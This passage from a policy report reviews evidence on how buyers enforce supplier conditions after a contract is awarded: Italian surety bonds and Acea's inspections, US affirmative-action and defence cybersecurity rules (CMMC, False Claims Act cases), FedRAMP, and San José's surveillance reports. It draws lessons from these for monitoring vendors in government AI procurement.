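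Construction contracts in the middle group lost both government oversight and the bond, while other service contracts lost only the oversight. Comparing the two gives an estimate of the bond's effect. In the 2018 paper, losing the bond made scores 9% worse on time and 4.2% worse on cost. The published version, *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2022), estimates that bonds improve results by 10.5% on delays and 3.7% on extra costs. After subtracting the price of the bonds, that would save about 4% of the federal construction budget.

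Sureties check up on contractors, as the government's procurement officers do, but sureties lose money if they choose badly or stop paying attention. A similar guarantee could work for an AI condition with a clear test of failure, such as a promise to delete data within seven days. A promise that a model will treat people fairly would be much harder to insure.

### Inspections with and without consequences

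The Roman utility company Acea provides a more direct test of what makes suppliers keep safety conditions. In 2007, after fatal accidents, it introduced a checklist of 136 safety and quality items for the firms that maintain its electricity network. Its inspectors had visited sites before, but the company had rarely imposed penalties, partly to avoid legal disputes and partly to stay on good terms with its suppliers. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) analyses ten years of the new inspections, which covered 634 contracts and 73 suppliers. Acea chose the sites at random each week. It also drew its inspection teams at random, which made it harder for suppliers to collude with inspectors.

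The new inspections started in October 2007, and for about two months Acea told suppliers only that it was modernising its records. Suppliers complied with about a quarter of the items inspected. On December 20, Acea announced that the scores would count towards future contracts. Compliance rose almost immediately and passed 80% before Acea had awarded any contracts under the new system. That system gave price 75% of the weight and the supplier's record 25%.

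| Type of item | Before the announcement | After it, but before scores counted | While scores counted | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Site regularity | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Documentation | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| Underground works | 40% | 69% | 91% | 89% |

The prices Acea paid did not change significantly overall. Its customers had fewer blackouts, both in absolute terms and compared with those of other Italian utilities. Its water network, which Acea had left out of the scheme, did not improve. The researchers estimated the yearly benefit of fewer fatal accidents at €3.5 million to €5.3 million.

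Suppliers improved fastest on the items that carried the most weight in the score and on those they could fix quickly, as theories about measured and unmeasured tasks predict. But delays and cost overruns, which the score left out, did not get worse. Acea stopped counting the scores after 36 auctions because its lawyers worried that judging bidders on their records broke European procurement rules. It kept the inspections and gave its inspectors the power to block payments over major violations, and compliance stayed at around 90%.

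The site inspections had no comparison group, so the evidence that the announcement caused the improvement is the timing. The researchers also helped design the scheme. Still, the improvement was very large, and some of the items were as simple as whether workers had helmets. Suppliers had been ignoring conditions that any inspector could check in seconds, and inspections alone had not made them comply.

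### Hiring rules that outlasted the contract

Acea never stopped inspecting, so we cannot learn from its suppliers what happens to a condition when the pressure ends. The most useful evidence on that question comes from a social condition that the US government attached to its contracts for almost sixty years. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, required federal contractors to take active steps against discrimination in hiring. Firms with at least 50 employees and a contract of at least $50,000 had to write a plan for each workplace, update it every year and make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce.

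Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used yearly reports on the racial make-up of private workplaces from 1978 to 2004. He lined up 36,030 workplaces by the year their firm first became a federal contractor and compared them with workplaces that never had a federal contract. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend in both groups. Afterwards the share rose at the contractors' workplaces, and after five years it was about 0.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, from a starting point of around 13.5%.

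Miller then aligned the same workplaces by the year after their last contract, when the employers no longer had to meet the condition. The Black share rose by another 0.8 percentage points over the next five years. Growth was about half as fast as just before the contract ended, but it continued for more than a decade. If contractors had complied only because someone might check, the gains should have stopped or reversed.

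Miller found that employers who later won another contract showed no more persistence than those who did not, which is evidence against the idea that they kept going in the hope of winning one. He thinks part of the explanation is that contractors had invested in better ways of judging applicants, such as trained personnel staff, job tests and links with schools, which may be profitable to keep using once a firm has paid for them. He could not rule out other explanations, such as employers changing their minds about Black applicants after hiring more of them.

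This is evidence against the idea that conditions start to weaken as soon as checking stops. It also fits poorly with the idea that suppliers comply only when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is large enough. In 2004, a busy year for reviews, the Labor Department reviewed only about 1% of covered workplaces. By 2001, the government had barred just 43 companies from federal contracts under the order, out of more than 500,000 contractors since 1972, and it later reinstated most of them. The effect was larger in firms with several workplaces, which were more likely to face a review, so enforcement did matter. But many employers seem to have done more than the risk of a penalty would have required.

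Later evidence is much less encouraging. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a Census Bureau working paper, applied a method based on Miller's to data from 2000–2014 and found no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. A later version also looked at workplaces that the government had audited, and found that complying with the law as written was often disconnected from meaningful change. Firms can produce a plan for an auditor more easily than they can change whom they hire. The earlier and later results overlap by only a few years, so the order may have worked at first and later become a paperwork exercise.

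President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Miller's results suggest that some employers would keep the hiring methods they had developed under it. But the former contractors he studied left a system that still covered about a quarter of the US workforce, and schools and employment agencies still served the firms that remained. The revocation ended the duty for all contractors at once, so his results are a weak guide to its effects.

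For AI, whether a condition requires a one-off investment or a repeated cost may matter more than how strictly the government enforces it. A supplier that builds an automatic system for deleting old records has little reason to dismantle it when the contract ends, while one that pays reviewers every month to check a sample of decisions saves money as soon as it stops. Buyers who expect their attention to fade would do better to ask for safeguards that need only a one-off investment where they can.

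### What carries over to AI conditions

The prediction from contract theory that these studies best support is that checking works only when it can lead to a remedy. Acea's inspectors used the same checklist before and after December 2007, and compliance changed when the scores began to have consequences. The Italian court results also support the prediction, though less strongly. The federal cutoff results are at least compatible with it, because crossing the cutoff brought more checks without making it easier to act on the findings.

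The prediction that suppliers keep easily checked conditions more often than vague ones seems to hold only once somebody is prepared to act on the results. Before the announcement, Acea's suppliers were breaking some of the conditions that were easiest to check.

These studies leave the other two predictions largely untested. None of the researchers measured what it would cost a buyer to replace its supplier, so it is unclear whether lock-in explains why so few firms were barred under the hiring order. None of them compared routine inspection with waiting for complaints, either.

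How well the results apply to AI contracts depends on the condition. Inspectors can check whether a supplier deleted its records on time, kept its logs or sent its reports, much as they can check whether a worker wore a helmet, so there is no obvious reason why Acea's method would fail for these conditions. Fairness and accuracy are harder to inspect, and each update may require a new inspection.

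Acea also had a steady supply of new contracts to offer, which many AI buyers lack. A city that buys one benefit-screening system every ten years cannot promise a supplier much in return for a good record. It could get some of the same effect by sharing its inspection results with other cities that use the same checklist.

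## Cybersecurity conditions in US federal contracts

The US Defense Department has spent ten years trying to enforce conditions on the computer networks of private companies. Compliance is much harder to see than whether a worker is wearing a helmet, which Acea's inspectors could tell at a glance. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that about 200,000 companies supply the department. Many of them hold controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but which a law or policy requires the government to protect, such as technical data about weapons.

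### A clause that nobody had to check

The main condition is DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the defence supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The Department of Defense has had to include it in all its contracts and grants since October 2016. Companies that hold the protected information must meet the 110 security requirements in NIST's SP 800-171, which cover matters such as who can log in and how the company handles portable drives and guards its buildings. The clause also requires companies to report a cyberattack within 72 hours, the same limit that GSA later set for reporting violations of its AI clause.

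Companies could meet the standard by implementing its 110 requirements or by writing a plan to do so. When a company bid for a contract, it attested that it complied or would comply, and the contracting office had no duty to check.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), which the Secretary of Defense requested in 2018, began with 26 of the 12,075 suppliers with contracts worth $1 million or more. Auditors dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the company held no protected information, or the information was on government computers. All nine of the others had deficiencies. The sample was not random, so it doesn't show how common deficiencies were among the other suppliers. But the auditors also found that contracting offices did not always know which suppliers held protected information,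 so the offices could not have checked them all.

The faults varied in severity. One company let its computers stay unlocked for an hour because employees had complained about typing their passwords. Another locked an account after three wrong passwords but allowed three more tries every 25 minutes. The auditors called this unlimited guessing, though it allows about 170 guesses a day, which would threaten only a weak password. An earlier audit had criticised the same company for not keeping reports of network activity. It had since installed a tool to produce them, but on only 18 of its more than 200 devices.

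SP 800-171 requires computers to lock after a period of inactivity but does not specify how long. The auditors wanted a 15-minute limit, but the office of the department's chief information officer replied that federal rules did not allow it to require one. Even a detailed technical standard can leave the kind of gaps that Hart and colleagues described.

The officials responsible for these contracts gave several reasons for not checking. An Army Corps of Engineers representative did not know about the clause. A Missile Defense Agency official said the agency had no contractual authority to oversee suppliers' networks. A Navy lawyer thought a company's own certification was sufficient oversight. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which administers many contracts for the department, said it lacked the resources to review every supplier. A November 2018 memorandum had given contracting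 offices the authority to check, but the auditors still found officials who were unsure whether they had it.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarizes five audits of 29 contractors. In each audit, contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors complied with cybersecurity requirements. In four of the five, auditors found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or a second proof of identity at login. The auditors made 116 recommendations about these weaknesses, and 24 were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

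### Scores without a pass mark

The department tried to make self-attestation more informative in late 2020, when it began requiring suppliers to enter a score in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203. The scoring method, DoD (2020), gave these scores a confidence level of "Low" because companies produced them themselves. Department staff could carry out more thorough assessments, which received higher confidence levels.

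PubKGroup's *Parsing the Meaning of Performance Risk Scores* notes that the Department of Defense set no passing score. The Air Force's *5304.7303 Policy* requires contracting officers to record that they verified a supplier's score and whether they accepted its security plan. An officer could therefore complete the paperwork whether a company scored 20 points or 110.

The scores that contractors report to the government have been poor. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned a survey of 302 defence contractors, whose average score rose from 33 to 51 in a year but was still well short of the requirements (MeriTalk, 2026). Over the same year, the share of companies that were very or extremely confident in their score fell from 89% to 65%. Companies may have looked at their networks more carefully as outside assessments approached and found that their earlier scores were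 too generous.

Outside assessments by a security firm agree with the inspector general's finding that full compliance was rare. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* reports that none of the companies the firm assessed met every requirement. Large companies had put nearly 60% of the controls in place and smaller ones 34%. These figures may be worse than those for all suppliers, because companies that hire an assessor may already suspect a problem and the firm has an interest in finding one.

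### Certification by outside assessors

Congress told the department in its defence act for 2020 to develop a consistent framework for suppliers' cybersecurity. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It was meant to verify that companies had done what most of them had already promised. After complaints about cost and complexity, the department simplified the plan in 2021 and issued the final program rule in October 2024. CMMC has three levels:

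| Level | What the company holds | Requirements | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company, every three years, or an outside assessor if the information is defence-related |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110 plus 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years |

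At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. The company needs the required level at the time of award, so most outside checking happens before the contract is signed. For up to three years after that, the department again relies on self-attestation unless it sends its own assessors.

Companies choose and pay their outside assessors, who need authorisation from the Cyber AB, a private accreditation body. An assessor could lose that authorisation for bad work, but does not pay for the damage if hackers break into a company it certified. A surety that guarantees a construction contract has much more to lose from a careless check.

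#### The pause

CMMC entered contracts on November 10, 2025, at the start of a three-year rollout. Phase 1 mostly required self-assessments. Phase 2 was due to require outside assessments for Level 2 from November 10, 2026, but the department suspended it on July 13, 2026, and set up a task force to review the whole program.

In *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, Lopez (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors. The shortage was foreseeable, as there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, and GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not worked out what to do if there were too few assessors. Officials told GAO that they could waive the assessments, but GAO replied that waivers would not fix the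 underlying problem and that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose.

About 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov. By July 2026, only 1,717 companies had it. Certificates last three years, so assessors would have to issue about 2,200 a month to keep all 80,000 certified, and in their best month they issued 279. But Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) argues that assessors could already have certified more than 2,900 companies, and that many companies were not ready for assessment. Summit 7, which sells help with getting ready, may still be right that assessors had idle time in the spring, and Davies may be right that there would be far too few of them if everyone applied at once.

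The department's own staff were not ready either. The program office thought that 70% of the relevant purchasing staff, about 113,000 people, should take an introductory online course within a year of the program's start. GAO reports that 267 had completed it by September 2025.

The original clause still binds suppliers. For now, the Department of War's *About CMMC* lists only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 and selected government assessments. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and in late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Most respondents to a survey by Redspin, another CMMC services firm, were still working toward Level 2 or already had it, as MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC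 Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports. Some of them may expect the requirement to return.

### The case against certification

Small businesses make up about three quarters of the department's suppliers, and their complaints were the main cause of the pause. The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts small businesses' compliance costs at more than $7 billion. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026), Callye Keen, who runs a small defence manufacturer in Virginia, described the choice he faces each year: "Do I buy another piece of equipment? Do I invest in a robot?" If firms like his leave, the department will also have fewer suppliers to switch to.

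However, most of the 110 requirements were not new. A company that had kept its promise to meet them since 2016 would have to pay only for the assessment and some extra documents. Much of the predicted cost is therefore probably for work that companies had already told the government they were doing or would do. The cost may be a reason to make the requirements easier for small machine shops, and *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that universities have asked for more flexibility too. The cost is not a good reason to accept untrue attestations, though.

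Davies also objects that certification measures the wrong thing. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, quotes her as saying that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment describes a network on one day while attackers keep changing their methods. She also pointed out that CMMC did not mention manufacturers' production-line machinery. These are strong criticisms of a three-year certificate, but they apply equally to self-assessment, which the department has kept and which has no outside check. The outside assessors asked how the government would now prove that its suppliers follow the rules, and Davies said the department still had to solve this. The department also requested comments on making better use of self-attestation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy.

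Some of the burden comes from the government. Companies told the task force that the department marks protected information inconsistently, so they can't always tell what they have to protect. The inspector general had reported in 2019 that offices did not mark such documents properly.

The delays have also hurt the companies that took the condition seriously. According to DefenseScoop, Davies told those that had already paid for assessments that the money was not "spent in vain" because they had improved their security. But they had also paid to be eligible for contracts that their uncertified rivals can now win, and they may wait until the last moment next time. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues against loosening the standard now. Even The Cyber AB, whose work depends on certification, supports cutting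 duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations.

### False attestations and fraud law

With outside assessment paused, the main legal threat to a company that lies about its security is the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era fraud law. It makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment liable to the government. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't avoid liability by choosing not to check its own security.

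Suppose a company says it meets the 110 requirements, wins a contract partly for that reason, and sends monthly invoices for three years. If it knew its statement was false, each of the 36 invoices may be a false claim. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim of up to $27,018 in 2023. The penalties alone could reach about $970,000.

A private citizen can also sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money, usually 15% to 30%. This matters because employees often know about a breach that the customer cannot see. In October 2021 the Justice Department started a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to pursue such cases, and by October 2023 the inspector general's experts had helped with five investigations.

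Whistleblowers brought all three of the following cases:

- Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, agreed to pay $9 million in 2022. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity director at the company, had sued it for misrepresenting its compliance. The two sides settled on the second day of the trial, and he received $2.61 million.
- Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million in 2024 over 15 defence and space agency contracts. The former chief information officer of its Applied Research Laboratory had sued.
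- MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that worked for the Army and the Air Force, agreed to pay $4.6 million in 2025. It had given itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that the true figure was −142, but it did not correct the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

No court ruled on whether these organisations had broken the law, but the cases show a way round two obstacles that contract theory predicts. Someone inside the company reports the breach, so the buyer doesn't need to find it. The Justice Department or the whistleblower brings the case, so the office that depends on the supplier doesn't have to choose between punishing it and keeping its product.

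This remedy can be slow, and recoveries are small compared with the cost of compliance. Markus sued in 2015 and waited seven years for the settlement. Pacific CMMC Intelligence's *The November 2026 Deadline Is Real* (2026), a newsletter for contractors, puts cybersecurity settlements at $52 million in the last fiscal year, less than 1% of the estimated cost of compliance for small businesses. A company that expects its employees to keep quiet might therefore still save money by lying about its compliance.

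The False Claims Act punishes false statements, not poor security, so a company that honestly reports a security score of −100 has made no false statement to punish. The Supreme Court also held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a false statement must be material to payment. If the government knew that a supplier was breaking a requirement and paid in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. Ignoring known violations after the award can therefore weaken the one remedy that doesn't depend on the contracting officer.

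### FedRAMP and continuous monitoring

The government designed the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to include regular checks after approval. The program began in 2011, several years before the defence clause took its present form, and covers cloud services, meaning software and storage that a supplier runs on its own computers. An independent assessor tests the service against a list of security controls, an agency authorises it, and other agencies can then rely on the same assessment.

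After authorisation, the supplier must scan its systems for weaknesses every month, send agencies the results with a list of what it has not yet fixed, and pay for a new assessment each year. Agencies should read this material and act on it. On paper, FedRAMP covers the first four of the five enforcement steps. The fifth depends on an agency's willingness to stop using a service.

Agencies did not always meet their own obligations. In 2019 GAO reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed used some cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, and that one of them used 90 such services. OMB had made the scheme mandatory but did not effectively monitor whether agencies complied. In 2023 GAO found that the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor and the Treasury had plans for continuous monitoring of the cloud systems it reviewed but did not always carry them out.

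Sharing the reports may be part of the reason, since each agency that receives the same monthly file can assume that another is reading it. Suppliers kept producing the data, which was an improvement on the defence clause, but the data offers no protection if nobody reads it.

GSA, which runs FedRAMP, began redesigning the program in March 2025 under the name FedRAMP 20x. The redesign replaces much of the written description of security controls with evidence that software can collect and check automatically. This should make monitoring cheaper and more frequent, which addresses part of Davies's complaint about assessments that cover a single day. An official still has to decide what to do when the software reports a failure.

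### How AI conditions differ

The Defense Department had one list of requirements for every supplier that held protected information, and the list changed slowly. The department's certification still uses the second revision of SP 800-171, from 2020, although NIST published a third in May 2024. Officials of the accreditation body told GAO that updating the training and examinations after a rule change could take up to a year. Even with such a stable list, the department took nine years to start putting certification into contracts, and then paused the main part of it.

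There is no equivalent list of requirements for AI. An assessor can ask an employee to log in and see whether the system requires a second proof of identity, and the result will usually be the same the next day. The result of a language model test depends on the questions and on who is asking them, and NIST officials acknowledged to GAO that no universal test exists yet. A three-year certificate could also outlast several versions of the model it covered.

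Some conditions on AI do resemble the 110 requirements, though, such as limiting who can see a city's data and reporting break-ins. The inspector general's 2020 audit of the department's AI data and technology, one of the five, assessed just two contractors and made 14 recommendations about cybersecurity weaknesses. A buyer could ask for these basic protections now, without waiting for researchers to agree on how to measure fairness.

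Accuracy and fairness conditions need something closer to FedRAMP's monthly reports, with the buyer or an independent tester choosing the test questions. The False Claims Act could help enforce such a condition if the supplier had to state facts that someone could prove wrong. A supplier that reports an error rate of 2% when its own tests found 9% has made a false statement, and an employee who has seen the tests can show it. If the contract requires only a promise that the system is fair, the same employee would have much less evidence to take to court.

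## Governments that kept checking after purchase

GAO found that some federal departments had plans for monitoring their cloud services but did not always carry them out. San José, California, pays staff to read the records of how its police use surveillance technology and to publish what they find. Most of what outsiders know about this program comes from the city itself, which makes it hard to judge.

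### San José's risk tiers and use plans

When a San José department proposes a technology that collects personal information, the city's Digital Privacy Office first judges how risky the use would be. It considers what the city will do with the information, how sensitive the information is, and whether people will know about the collection and agree to it. A sensor that anonymously counts pedestrians to make a junction safer would rank low. A camera that identifies drivers without their consent, to catch offenders, would rank much higher. The San Francisco Controller's Office, which looked at the program for its 2025 audit, describes three tiers:

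| Risk | What the city requires before use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The risk assessment only | Privacy Office |
| Middle | A use plan, posted online for public comment | Privacy Office |
| High | A use plan posted for comment, in-person meetings with residents, and a published privacy review | Privacy Office, after the City Manager's Office and the council have considered the review |

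San José's version of a use policy is called a Data Usage Protocol. The protocol for licence plate readers lists what police may use them for, requires a yearly report, and gives residents a permanent way to comment. Protocols also define the figures a department must report each year, so it can't choose which ones to publish after seeing its results.

The office can refuse a proposal. City of San José's *Privacy in Practice* describes a supplier's proposal to put the city's license plate records in a shared database open to every police agency using the supplier's system. The city rejected it because other agencies could have searched the records without the city's approval, perhaps for immigration cases. San José shares plate data only with other California agencies and approves each one separately. In Mountain View, a statewide search setting had given access to agencies that the city's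 police never approved.

### What the yearly reports contain

The City of San José's *Annual Usage Report for Automated License Plate Readers* (2024) covers 2023, when the city had 149 cameras. The cameras read about 264 million plates and produced 167,014 alerts for vehicles police were looking for. Police opened 93,291 records.

The Privacy Office also ran its own accuracy test, in which the cameras read 317 of 358 plates correctly, or 89%. According to the report, accuracy was at least 80% in any weather, but on cloudy or rainy nights the cameras read only 26 plates, 21 of them correctly, so the true rate for those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 91%. Still, the city tested the system on its own streets instead of repeating the supplier's figure, and it told the police to improve accuracy at night.

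The privacy officer also reviewed the access logs and confirmed that every user who opened the data belonged to a California law enforcement agency. Most entries included a case number, but some had only a reason, such as "Stolen Vehicle". The officer found that police had complied with the use plan, and recommended more training on entering the right incident number and a study of whether the cameras deter crime.

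San José's report for the same year on its gunshot detection system classed 172 alerts (64%) as true and 51 (19%) as false. Another 10 were duplicates, and staff could not classify 37. San Francisco's equivalent report gave only the number of alerts. San José classed 33% of alerts as false up to July 7 and 6% afterwards. The supplier may have improved the system, or police may have changed how they classified alerts, and a council member who saw the figures could ask which. San José's report has no figure for gunshots that the system missed, which are much harder to count.

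### Testing the comparison with San Francisco

San José had four full-time employees and one part-time employee on its privacy and AI team, according to its privacy officer. San Francisco, a city of similar size, assigned one full-time employee to administer its surveillance ordinance. Staffing could plausibly explain the difference in reports, since employees have to test the plates and read the logs. But the staffing gap is probably smaller than it looks, because San José's team works on privacy and AI across the whole city and the San Francisco figure covers one law.

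The evidence for the two cities also differs. The San Francisco auditors tested what their own city's departments had done, but for San José they interviewed staff and read the city's handbook and yearly reports. San Francisco might also have looked good to someone who had only read its ordinance and interviewed the people who administer it.

San José's Privacy Office is separate from the police, but both belong to the same city government, whose leaders are enthusiastic about the cameras. *Why San José Leaders Embrace Flock* (Dodge, 2026) describes Mayor Matt Mahan climbing a ladder in April 2024 to install the city's 235th camera. An independent auditor could test whether the Privacy Office finds fault when it should. The San José City Auditor's Office lists seven reports from December 2025 to August 2026, and none is an audit of the privacy program, though there may have been an earlier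 one.

Later records are less reassuring than the 2023 report. San José released its police search log for July 1 to December 9, 2025 after a public records request. Have I Been Flocked found that only 34,288 of the 133,495 searches (25.7%) had a case number, though the privacy officer had reported two years earlier that most did. Officers may have become careless, or they may have typed case numbers in the reason field, which the city blacked out before releasing the log. An outsider can't tell which, and the privacy officer had recommended more training on this same point.

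In 2026 San José fired an officer who had used the license plate database while off duty to find a person who had accused one of his relatives of domestic violence. He told the relative where the accuser's car was. KQED's *It's Not Illegal for California Police to Misuse Flock Data* (2026) reports that city officials then called for more audits of searches, and that the mayor and vice mayor wanted the state to allow criminal penalties. Even if a yearly review caught such a search, it would be too late to protect the person the officer was looking for.

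San José's 2023 review would also have missed the searches of San Francisco's data that an intelligence center ran for outside agencies, because the center would have counted as a Californian user. San Francisco's police found those searches in their own audit, KTVU reported, even though the city had only one administrator for its ordinance. A city can therefore keep checking without a well-staffed privacy office.

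A city that hires five people to work on privacy and AI probably cares more about privacy than one that does not, and might have written better reports even with fewer staff. Two cities are too few to separate the effect of staffing from the effect of interest. San José's reports are good evidence that a city can set its measures in advance and then publish them, but much weaker evidence that its police follow the rules.

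### Other places with regular checks

San Diego has its own privacy board and requires yearly reports on its surveillance technology. In its *Revised Annual Report* (2025), the San Diego Police Department disclosed that it had shared license plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies, and listed them. It wrote that none of the cases involved immigration enforcement, and that it had stopped sharing the data after receiving guidance from the state's justice department. A department-wide order formalized the decision to stop in May 2025. The department also reported that other California forces could access the data for a brief period after launch.

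The yearly report alerted the council and the board to the breach, but the state's guidance ended it. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2025) then concluded that there was no practical independent way to confirm who had opened data on the supplier's cloud servers, so it recommended a yearly self-attestation from Flock instead.

San Diego kept adjusting its rules after the purchase, and by January 2026 the police department was on its *Second Modified Surveillance Use Policy* (2026). *Renewed calls for city to remove license plate readers after police use* (Letoi, 2026) reports new demands that November to suspend and audit the program after police used the readers for an internal investigation. The council voted that autumn to switch the cameras off. Continued checking can lead a government to drop a system as well as to run it better.

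Elsewhere, the quality of the checks varied with how clearly someone had defined them. During Austin's trial, the police department's risk management unit audited the plate readers every quarter against criteria from the council's resolution. The Austin Office of the City Auditor found the unit's figures generally accurate, though some data was missing or late, and thought clearer instructions and a schedule would fix this. In San Mateo County, a report published by the San Mateo County Superior Court found that police audits of plate readers were inconsistent in scope and rigour. Many of the faults matched those the state auditor had found in four other California agencies in 2019. The reviewers found no agency currently sharing data with other states, but most agencies could not show how they controlled sharing within California.

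### The GovAI Coalition's fact sheets

San José helped start the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and more than 600 public bodies have since joined. The coalition writes templates that a small city could not easily produce alone, including the AI FactSheet and a Vendor Agreement with standard contract terms. Suppliers are supposed to complete the FactSheet while an agency is deciding whether to buy, and those that join the coalition's registry also pledge to maintain their FactSheets. The coalition left formal adoption optional for member agencies, so a city can be a member without requiring the FactSheet.

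In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what suppliers had written. They estimated that hundreds of suppliers and more than 300 public bodies used the tool, but by October 2025 the coalition held only 39 completed sheets. Suppliers may have sent others directly to buyers. Two researchers scored the 39 sheets against a published three-level rubric and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

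The suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets earning the top score. They did much worse on the questions a buyer would need answered to check performance. Twenty-one sheets reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Twenty-two sheets received the lowest score on training data. Some of the reported numbers were hard to use, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", with no description of the test. No supplier reported results on a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products.

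One reason is that the coalition posts completed sheets in a public, searchable registry. Several suppliers treated the registry as free advertising, and a supplier that admits a weakness there reveals it to competitors as well as customers. Buyers didn't always press suppliers. A finance specialist in a small city said they cared only whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. The coalition's review checks mainly that a sheet is complete, and leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers.

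The researchers found a more modest use for the sheets. A vague answer gives an official something to ask about, and one city's privacy specialist said a supplier had been more open because it did not expect the city to use its answers against it. This is a reasonable case for using the FactSheet to start a conversation, but the buyer still needs to get the answers in writing, because a conversation does not bind the supplier.

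Kuehnert and colleagues volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which if anything makes their criticism more credible. They examined what each FactSheet contained, but did not study whether suppliers updated it after a sale or how often suppliers accept the Vendor Agreement. A FactSheet that is not updated describes the product as it was before the city bought it.

### Canada's impact assessments

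Canada's mandatory federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. Before launching an automated decision system, a federal institution must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which sets the system's impact level, and test the data and the model for accuracy and bias. For systems at the second impact level or above, it must also publish the assessment and a peer review before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

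The directive also applies after launch. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that institutions must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system changes, but that they do the monitoring themselves. The current US memorandum on high-impact AI takes much the same approach. Canada was also slow to apply the rules to older systems. According to *SCITUS* (2026), these had until June 24, 2026 to comply, more than seven years after the directive took effect.

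In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Each entry includes details such as the system's purpose, users, data sources and supplier. The entries contained little information about how much staff could overrule a system, what training they had, or how uncertain its results were. Das and colleagues warn that such a register could make accountability merely a performance, because the public can see that a system exists without being able to contest what it does.

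The fields described for Canada's register don't include whether a department completed an impact assessment, so the register doesn't give a completion rate. Dividing the number of published assessments by the register's 409 entries wouldn't give one either. Some of the systems are still in development, and departments use 86% of the entries internally to save time, so many may never make a decision about a person. Canada could make the rate possible to calculate by adding to each entry a link to the system's assessment or a note explaining why it doesn't need one. Auditors would then know which systems to look at first.

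### Proposed fixes and their record

Governments have tried versions of most of the fixes reformers propose, though often only once or twice, or for something other than AI.

| Proposed fix | Where it has a record | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Review at renewal | Austin, Redwood City | Both cities reopened the decision after breaches or gaps came to light |
| New approval after a major update | Seattle | Partial: the council voted on one expansion, but a department added AI elsewhere without asking |
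| Approval that expires unless renewed | A proposal for city AI contracts | Untested |
| Payment tied to monitoring | Acea, for electrical work | Compliance stayed at about 90%; no AI result |
| A funded checker | San José, Seattle | Regular reports, and breaches found in Seattle |
| Fact sheets required at renewal | A proposal for US states | Untested |
| Routine publication of search logs | Partial releases, mostly on request | Outsiders found breaches; regular publication untested |

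Review at renewal works best when someone has collected evidence during the contract. Austin's council had ordered an audit before the trial ended, and Redwood City had searched its log before choosing a new supplier. San Francisco's Flock contract comes up for renewal in February 2027, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026). The city tightened its rules in October 2026, but similar laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches, according to Sturm's *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* (2026). If the police keep a count of breaches until February, the supervisors will have evidence of whether the new rules are working when they decide on renewal.

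Kim and Kesari's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would make supplier fact sheets a condition of both award and renewal. The idea is untested, and the coalition's experience suggests that it would need a further rule, because a buyer that accepts sheets without performance figures at the start will probably accept them again five years later. The rule could require renewal sheets to report results from the buyer's own use, which the buyer could check.

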